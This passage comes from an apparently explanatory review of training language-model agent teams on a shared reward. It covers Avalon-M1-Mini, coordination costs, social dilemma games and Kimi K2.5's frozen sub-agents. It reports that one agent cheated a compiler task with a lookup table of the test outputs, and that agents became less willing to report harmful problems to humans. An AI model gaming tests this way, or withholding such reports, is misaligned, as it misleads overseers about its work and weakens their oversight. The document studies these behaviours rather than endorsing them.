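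Zimmer and colleagues separate the agents that act from the users they affect. In traffic control, for example, the agents are the traffic lights, the users are the drivers, and the welfare function covers the drivers. The definition allows any number of users per agent, so welfare can include users outside the team. However, their training method assumes that each user's payoff depends on only one agent. This assumption fails in the market with two sellers, because the price, and therefore every customer's payoff, depends on both sellers' quantities.

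## Avalon-M1: an organisation of agents trained on one reward

The largest experiment to combine shared weights with one shared reward comes from the company General Reasoning. In November 2026, Zarov and colleagues described Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter language model they trained to work as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They measured the organisation's performance and how its members divided the work, and tested the model's behaviour in social dilemmas that were not part of its training.

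### A chief executive and its specialists

The chief executive starts every task alone. It reads the task, writes a plan and hires specialists, up to a limit that varies between attempts. It gives each specialist a title such as "Data Engineer", a job description and a set of tools. It can later fire specialists and hire others. All the agents run on the same weights, and the role description serves as an agent label.

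The agents share one set of files and a message board similar to Slack. An agent can post to a channel, write to one teammate, store a document in a common archive, or read the full record of another agent's work, including its reasoning. Agents see new messages only at the start of their next turn. This is more structure than Jha and colleagues gave their teams, which had no leader and no assigned roles.

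Zarov and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 38,374 examples from another language model. They then trained it with 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 environments. The agents' tasks included rebuilding well-known software in a different language, writing research reports and betting on past sports seasons.

A time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work. If only the finished result counted, one agent working for eight hours could earn as much reward as eight agents working for one. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt after two hours at the start of training, and raised the limit to just over five hours by the end. They favoured tasks that give partial credit, such as the share of software tests passed, so that an attempt stopped early could still earn a useful reward.

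They also subtracted reward when the chief executive hired fewer specialists than the limit allowed. The model therefore did not learn on its own that hiring helps, although it did have to learn whom to hire and what to do with them. In a fifth of the training attempts the limit was zero, so the chief executive worked alone.

### The same credit for every token

A team's return is the total reward that all its agents collect. Zarov and colleagues turned this return into an advantage in the same way as Jha and colleagues, but with groups of 16 attempts for most tasks. They gave every token written by a team's agents the same advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution.

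A rough calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose a team's return is the sum of nine independent contributions, one per agent, that all vary equally:

R = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉

The return then has nine times the variance of a single contribution. Judging one agent's choices from the team's return as precisely as from its own contribution therefore takes about nine times as many attempts, or about n times as many with n agents.

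Zarov and colleagues handled this noise with very large batches. Each update used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first and up to 900 groups (14,400 attempts) later. They say the method needed batches this large, and they doubt it would be enough by itself for teams of hundreds of agents.

A common advantage also reinforces every agent's behaviour when one agent cheats. In one environment, the team had to write a C compiler. One agent instead ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. This scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best previous honest attempt. During training, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to loopholes and other faults in 114 of the environments.

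### How much the organisation adds

Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. The largest gain was on a benchmark of research reports, from 34.7% to 54.8%.

This average includes runs in which the model worked alone, so the rise is not in itself evidence of better teamwork. At the end of training, the scores that Zarov and colleagues list average 48.7% for one agent, 52.8% with up to two hires, 53.2% with up to four and 52.3% with up to eight. A small team does better than one agent on average, but a larger team does no better than a small one.

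A team also produces far more text than one agent, and language models often improve when they can write more before answering. To allow for this, Zarov and colleagues ran a single agent that could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation. They also had eight agents work separately and another copy of the model choose one of their answers. The table shows averages across the 14 benchmarks on which they ran all four versions.

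| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| One agent, as many tokens as the organisation | 55.9% |
| Eight separate agents and a selector | 55.5% |
| Organisation with up to eight hires | 56.3% |

Zarov and colleagues report that the agent with equal tokens recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain. They calculated this on the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a choice that favours the organisation. Over all 14 benchmarks, the share was about nine tenths.

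The organisation's advantage depends on the task. On JobBench, a test of professional work, it scored 37.0%, compared with 33.0% for the agent with equal tokens and 25.2% for the separate agents. On a test of command-line work, the organisation scored 41.6%, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary single agent.

The clearer benefit is speed. The agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the organisation, and the separate agents took nearly twice as long. A hard mathematical proof took the organisation 48 minutes and the single agent 132. Zarov and colleagues calculated the times from logs, assuming a fixed writing speed, so that delays on busy servers did not affect the times.

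The model needed training to use the organisation well. Zarov and colleagues tested two other models in the same set-up, and their teams of eight hires scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower than one agent, while Avalon-M1-Mini gained 3.6 points with a team. One of the other models, Nemotron 3 Super, started from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so the difference between them must come from later training. However, the other models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation.

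### Lead engineers and reviewers

The organisations also changed their structure during training. In 15 environments where teams build software from scratch, engineers with "lead" in their title made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. Leads mostly built software rather than managing others. They made twice as many tool calls that produced work as other specialists did, and used 6.5% of their calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The other specialists tested, reviewed and extended what the lead had built, and read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's.

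The chief executives' plans changed in the same direction. Early in training, 71% of plans gave each specialist a separate component of the program to write. By the end, only 36% did, while the share with one main author supported by testers and reviewers had risen from 22% to 49%. The agents specialised in this way while sharing one set of weights.

The share of attempts in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one of these reviews, a critic checked a teammate's claim that if each number from 1 to 5 is coloured red or blue, two different numbers and their sum will always share a colour. The critic disproved it by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted another member's proof instead and got full marks.

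Offers of help rose even more. At the start of training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of attempts by teams with at least two specialists. Near the end, this happened in almost 60% of them.

Longer attempts could explain part of both increases, because the average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, leaving more time for at least one review or offer. If reviews had kept occurring at the same hourly rate, the share of attempts with a review would still have risen from 40% to about 63%. But agents also wrote and read 2,900 tokens of reviews per hour by the end, up from 900, so longer attempts don't fully explain the increase in reviews. The same calculation would raise the share of attempts with an offer of help only from 10% to about 18%, so longer attempts explain little of that rise. However, offers are weaker evidence of cooperation than a count of the help agents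 actually gave.

Cooperation also takes time away from the task. Suppose each link between two agents uses a fraction c of an agent's working time. In a team of n agents who all talk to each other, every agent has n − 1 links and spends this share of its time on coordination:

c(n − 1)

If the agents form a reporting tree instead, there are only n − 1 links in the whole team. Each link occupies two agents, so the average share is

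2c(n − 1)/n

The first formula grows without limit as the team grows, while the second, the tree formula, never exceeds 2c. In long tasks, teams with one specialist spent 12% of their working time on coordination, teams with up to four spent 27%, and teams with up to eight spent 30%. The tree formula fits these figures well with c at about 0.16, and the first formula fits them badly. The teams were not strict trees, though, because in larger teams the extra time went to contact between specialists rather than with the chief executive.

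Teams that coordinated a moderate amount earned the most reward. Among attempts at the same task, teams scored below average when they spent almost no time coordinating or more than 40% of their time on it. Small teams did best at 5% to 15%, and large teams at 15% to 20%. These are correlations, and harder tasks may make teams both talk more and score lower.

### Games outside the training

In the training tasks, an agent never gave anything up by helping a teammate, since both received the same advantage. At ten points during training, Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games where each player has its own payoff. They did not train it on any of these games, so any change in its behaviour had to carry over from the training tasks.

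In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between stag and hare for three rounds. Hare guarantees 4 tokens. Stag yields more, but only if at least six agents choose it. Everyone choosing stag and everyone choosing hare are both Nash equilibria, and the first is better for all. The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

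This kind of caution reinforces itself. An agent that chooses stag needs at least five of the other seven to join it. If each does so independently with probability 0.98, the hunt almost certainly succeeds, but at 0.56 it succeeds only 34% of the time. If a failed hunt yields nothing, a successful one must then yield about 12 tokens to match the guaranteed 4 on average. As in the climbing game, agents choose the safe action because their partners may not choose the better one. A shared policy can easily represent "always choose stag", so sharing weights does not force this result.

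The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 onwards. Openly self-interested language did not become more common.

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Each player decides how many of its tokens to put into a common pot, which then grows and is split equally. For example, if four players share a pot that doubles, each token contributed becomes two, but the contributor gets back only half a token. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens.

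The agents contributed about 50% of their endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and close to 50% at the end of training. Even the later versions started with generous contributions, but these then collapsed. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, so the agents could cooperate, but did so reliably only when they could be punished for holding back.

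A third game divided eight agents into two rival teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them to harm the other team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight. At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. That share fell to about 2% by step 150, then rose to between 10% and 12% at the end. Agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent this way or gave them to their own team. The common pool, the only option that helped the other team, never received more than 1%.

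Another scenario requires agents to take different roles. Eight crew members share a limited supply of air, and two must leave and die so that the other six can survive. If eight identical agents each decided independently to leave with probability 1/4, exactly two would leave only 31% of the time. These agents could talk and draw lots to choose who left. Over training, unnecessary departures fell from an average of 0.73 per run to 0.20.

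However, nobody had to obey the lottery, so it could work only if the agents had a reason to accept a role that was bad for them. At step 200, in two of 30 runs, most of the agents the lottery selected stayed on board and no one else volunteered, so the air ran out with six or seven agents still there.

In three safety scenarios, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts throughout training, but in two of them they became less likely to report the problem to humans.

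### What may have caused the changes

The experiment cannot show that training on a shared reward made the model better at teamwork but less willing to trust others, because Zarov and colleagues did not also train one agent alone on the same tasks with the same computing power, which they say they could not afford. Such an agent might also have become more cautious in the stag hunt.

One possible cause, unrelated to teams, is the training objective that Zarov and colleagues used for long tasks such as trading. It is close to the Kelly criterion, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, losing half of one's wealth counts as much as doubling it, so the objective discourages gambles that could lead to ruin. A model that learns this caution from betting might well prefer 4 guaranteed tokens to a risky hunt. The agents also reasoned at greater length as training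 went on, from about 700 words each in the stag hunt to about 1,100, which gave them more room to consider what could go wrong.

Zarov and colleagues report the games only from step 50, so the starting point is also unknown. The fall from 98% to 56% happened during training, and the model might have chosen stag less often before reinforcement learning began. All the results come from one training run. Public goods contributions rose by about 30 percentage points in 50 steps, then fell by 50 points over the next 50, so a second run could have ended at a quite different level.

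There is still good reason not to expect cooperation to carry over automatically. Training on a shared reward strengthens behaviour that raises the team's score, and an agent can raise that score without learning what to do when its own payoff conflicts with others'. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed payoffs gave coins away to selfish partners, but this was in the same game they had trained on. Avalon-M1-Mini faced new games whose instructions gave each player a separate payoff.

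Better controls are possible, at least for small models. Jha and colleagues trained solo agents on the same problems, with as many attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. When six agents searched the branching rooms for an exit, the team found it about 7 percentage points more often than six solo-trained agents working separately. With four agents, a team trained without messages succeeded 19 points less often, and agents that could communicate revisited each other's rooms about half as often. Jha and colleagues point out that the Avalon study lacks this kind of comparison.

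To find out whether the shared reward caused the changes in Avalon-M1-Mini, researchers would also need to train an organisation whose members received credit only for their own work. If that organisation became just as cautious in the stag hunt, the shared reward could not be the explanation. To find out whether shared weights matter, researchers would need to train another organisation whose members had separate weights.

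### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose a different design for its model Kimi K2.5. An orchestrator, which corresponds to the chief executive, breaks a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them. The launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Only the orchestrator learned during training, while the sub-agents' weights stayed frozen. The training method treated the sub-agents' work as part of the environment.

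The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, ambiguous credit and unstable training. As the website Prompt Engineering Guide explains, a correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent did well. A shared advantage can therefore reinforce mistakes, as it did with the voters in Zeng and colleagues' teams. Frozen sub-agents avoid this problem because they are not trained on the result.

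Training agents together can be unstable because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. If the sub-agents are learning too, an instruction that produced good work at one training step may produce something different at the next. Frozen sub-agents respond to the same instruction in the same way on average, so the orchestrator's problem is much closer to an ordinary single-agent one.

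Avalon-M1-Mini is evidence that a team of nine can learn despite these difficulties, given enough attempts per update. Moonshot AI may still have been right to avoid them. By the rough calculation above, a common reward for 100 sub-agents would require about 100 times as many attempts as individual credit, and Zarov and colleagues already used thousands of attempts per update for much smaller teams.

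Moonshot AI describes a common failure in training orchestrators, called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator goes back to doing the work one step at a time. An orchestrator can also add sub-agents that make no real progress in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that Kimi K2.5's training penalised this with a metric called Critical Steps. Zarov and colleagues guard against too little delegation with a penalty for hiring too few specialists. Neither project relied on the task reward alone to teach a model when to delegate.

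The choice of whom to train also limits what a team can learn. If only the orchestrator is trained, it could still discover many of the changes in Avalon's organisations, such as hiring a lead engineer, adding reviewers and giving most of the writing to one author. But frozen sub-agents cannot learn to write more useful reviews, offer help at the right moment or share what a teammate needs to know. In the number-sharing task of Jha and colleagues, the team succeeded because every member learned to send its number once and early, without a leader telling it to.

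No one has yet compared the two designs directly. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with frozen specialists, and according to the survey, Moonshot AI has not published enough about its optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce its training. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' small teams. Training the members together clearly helped only in the revision team, where one agent's work depended on how the other would respond. Freezing the sub-agents probably does little harm when they can work separately, and more when they have to adapt to one another.
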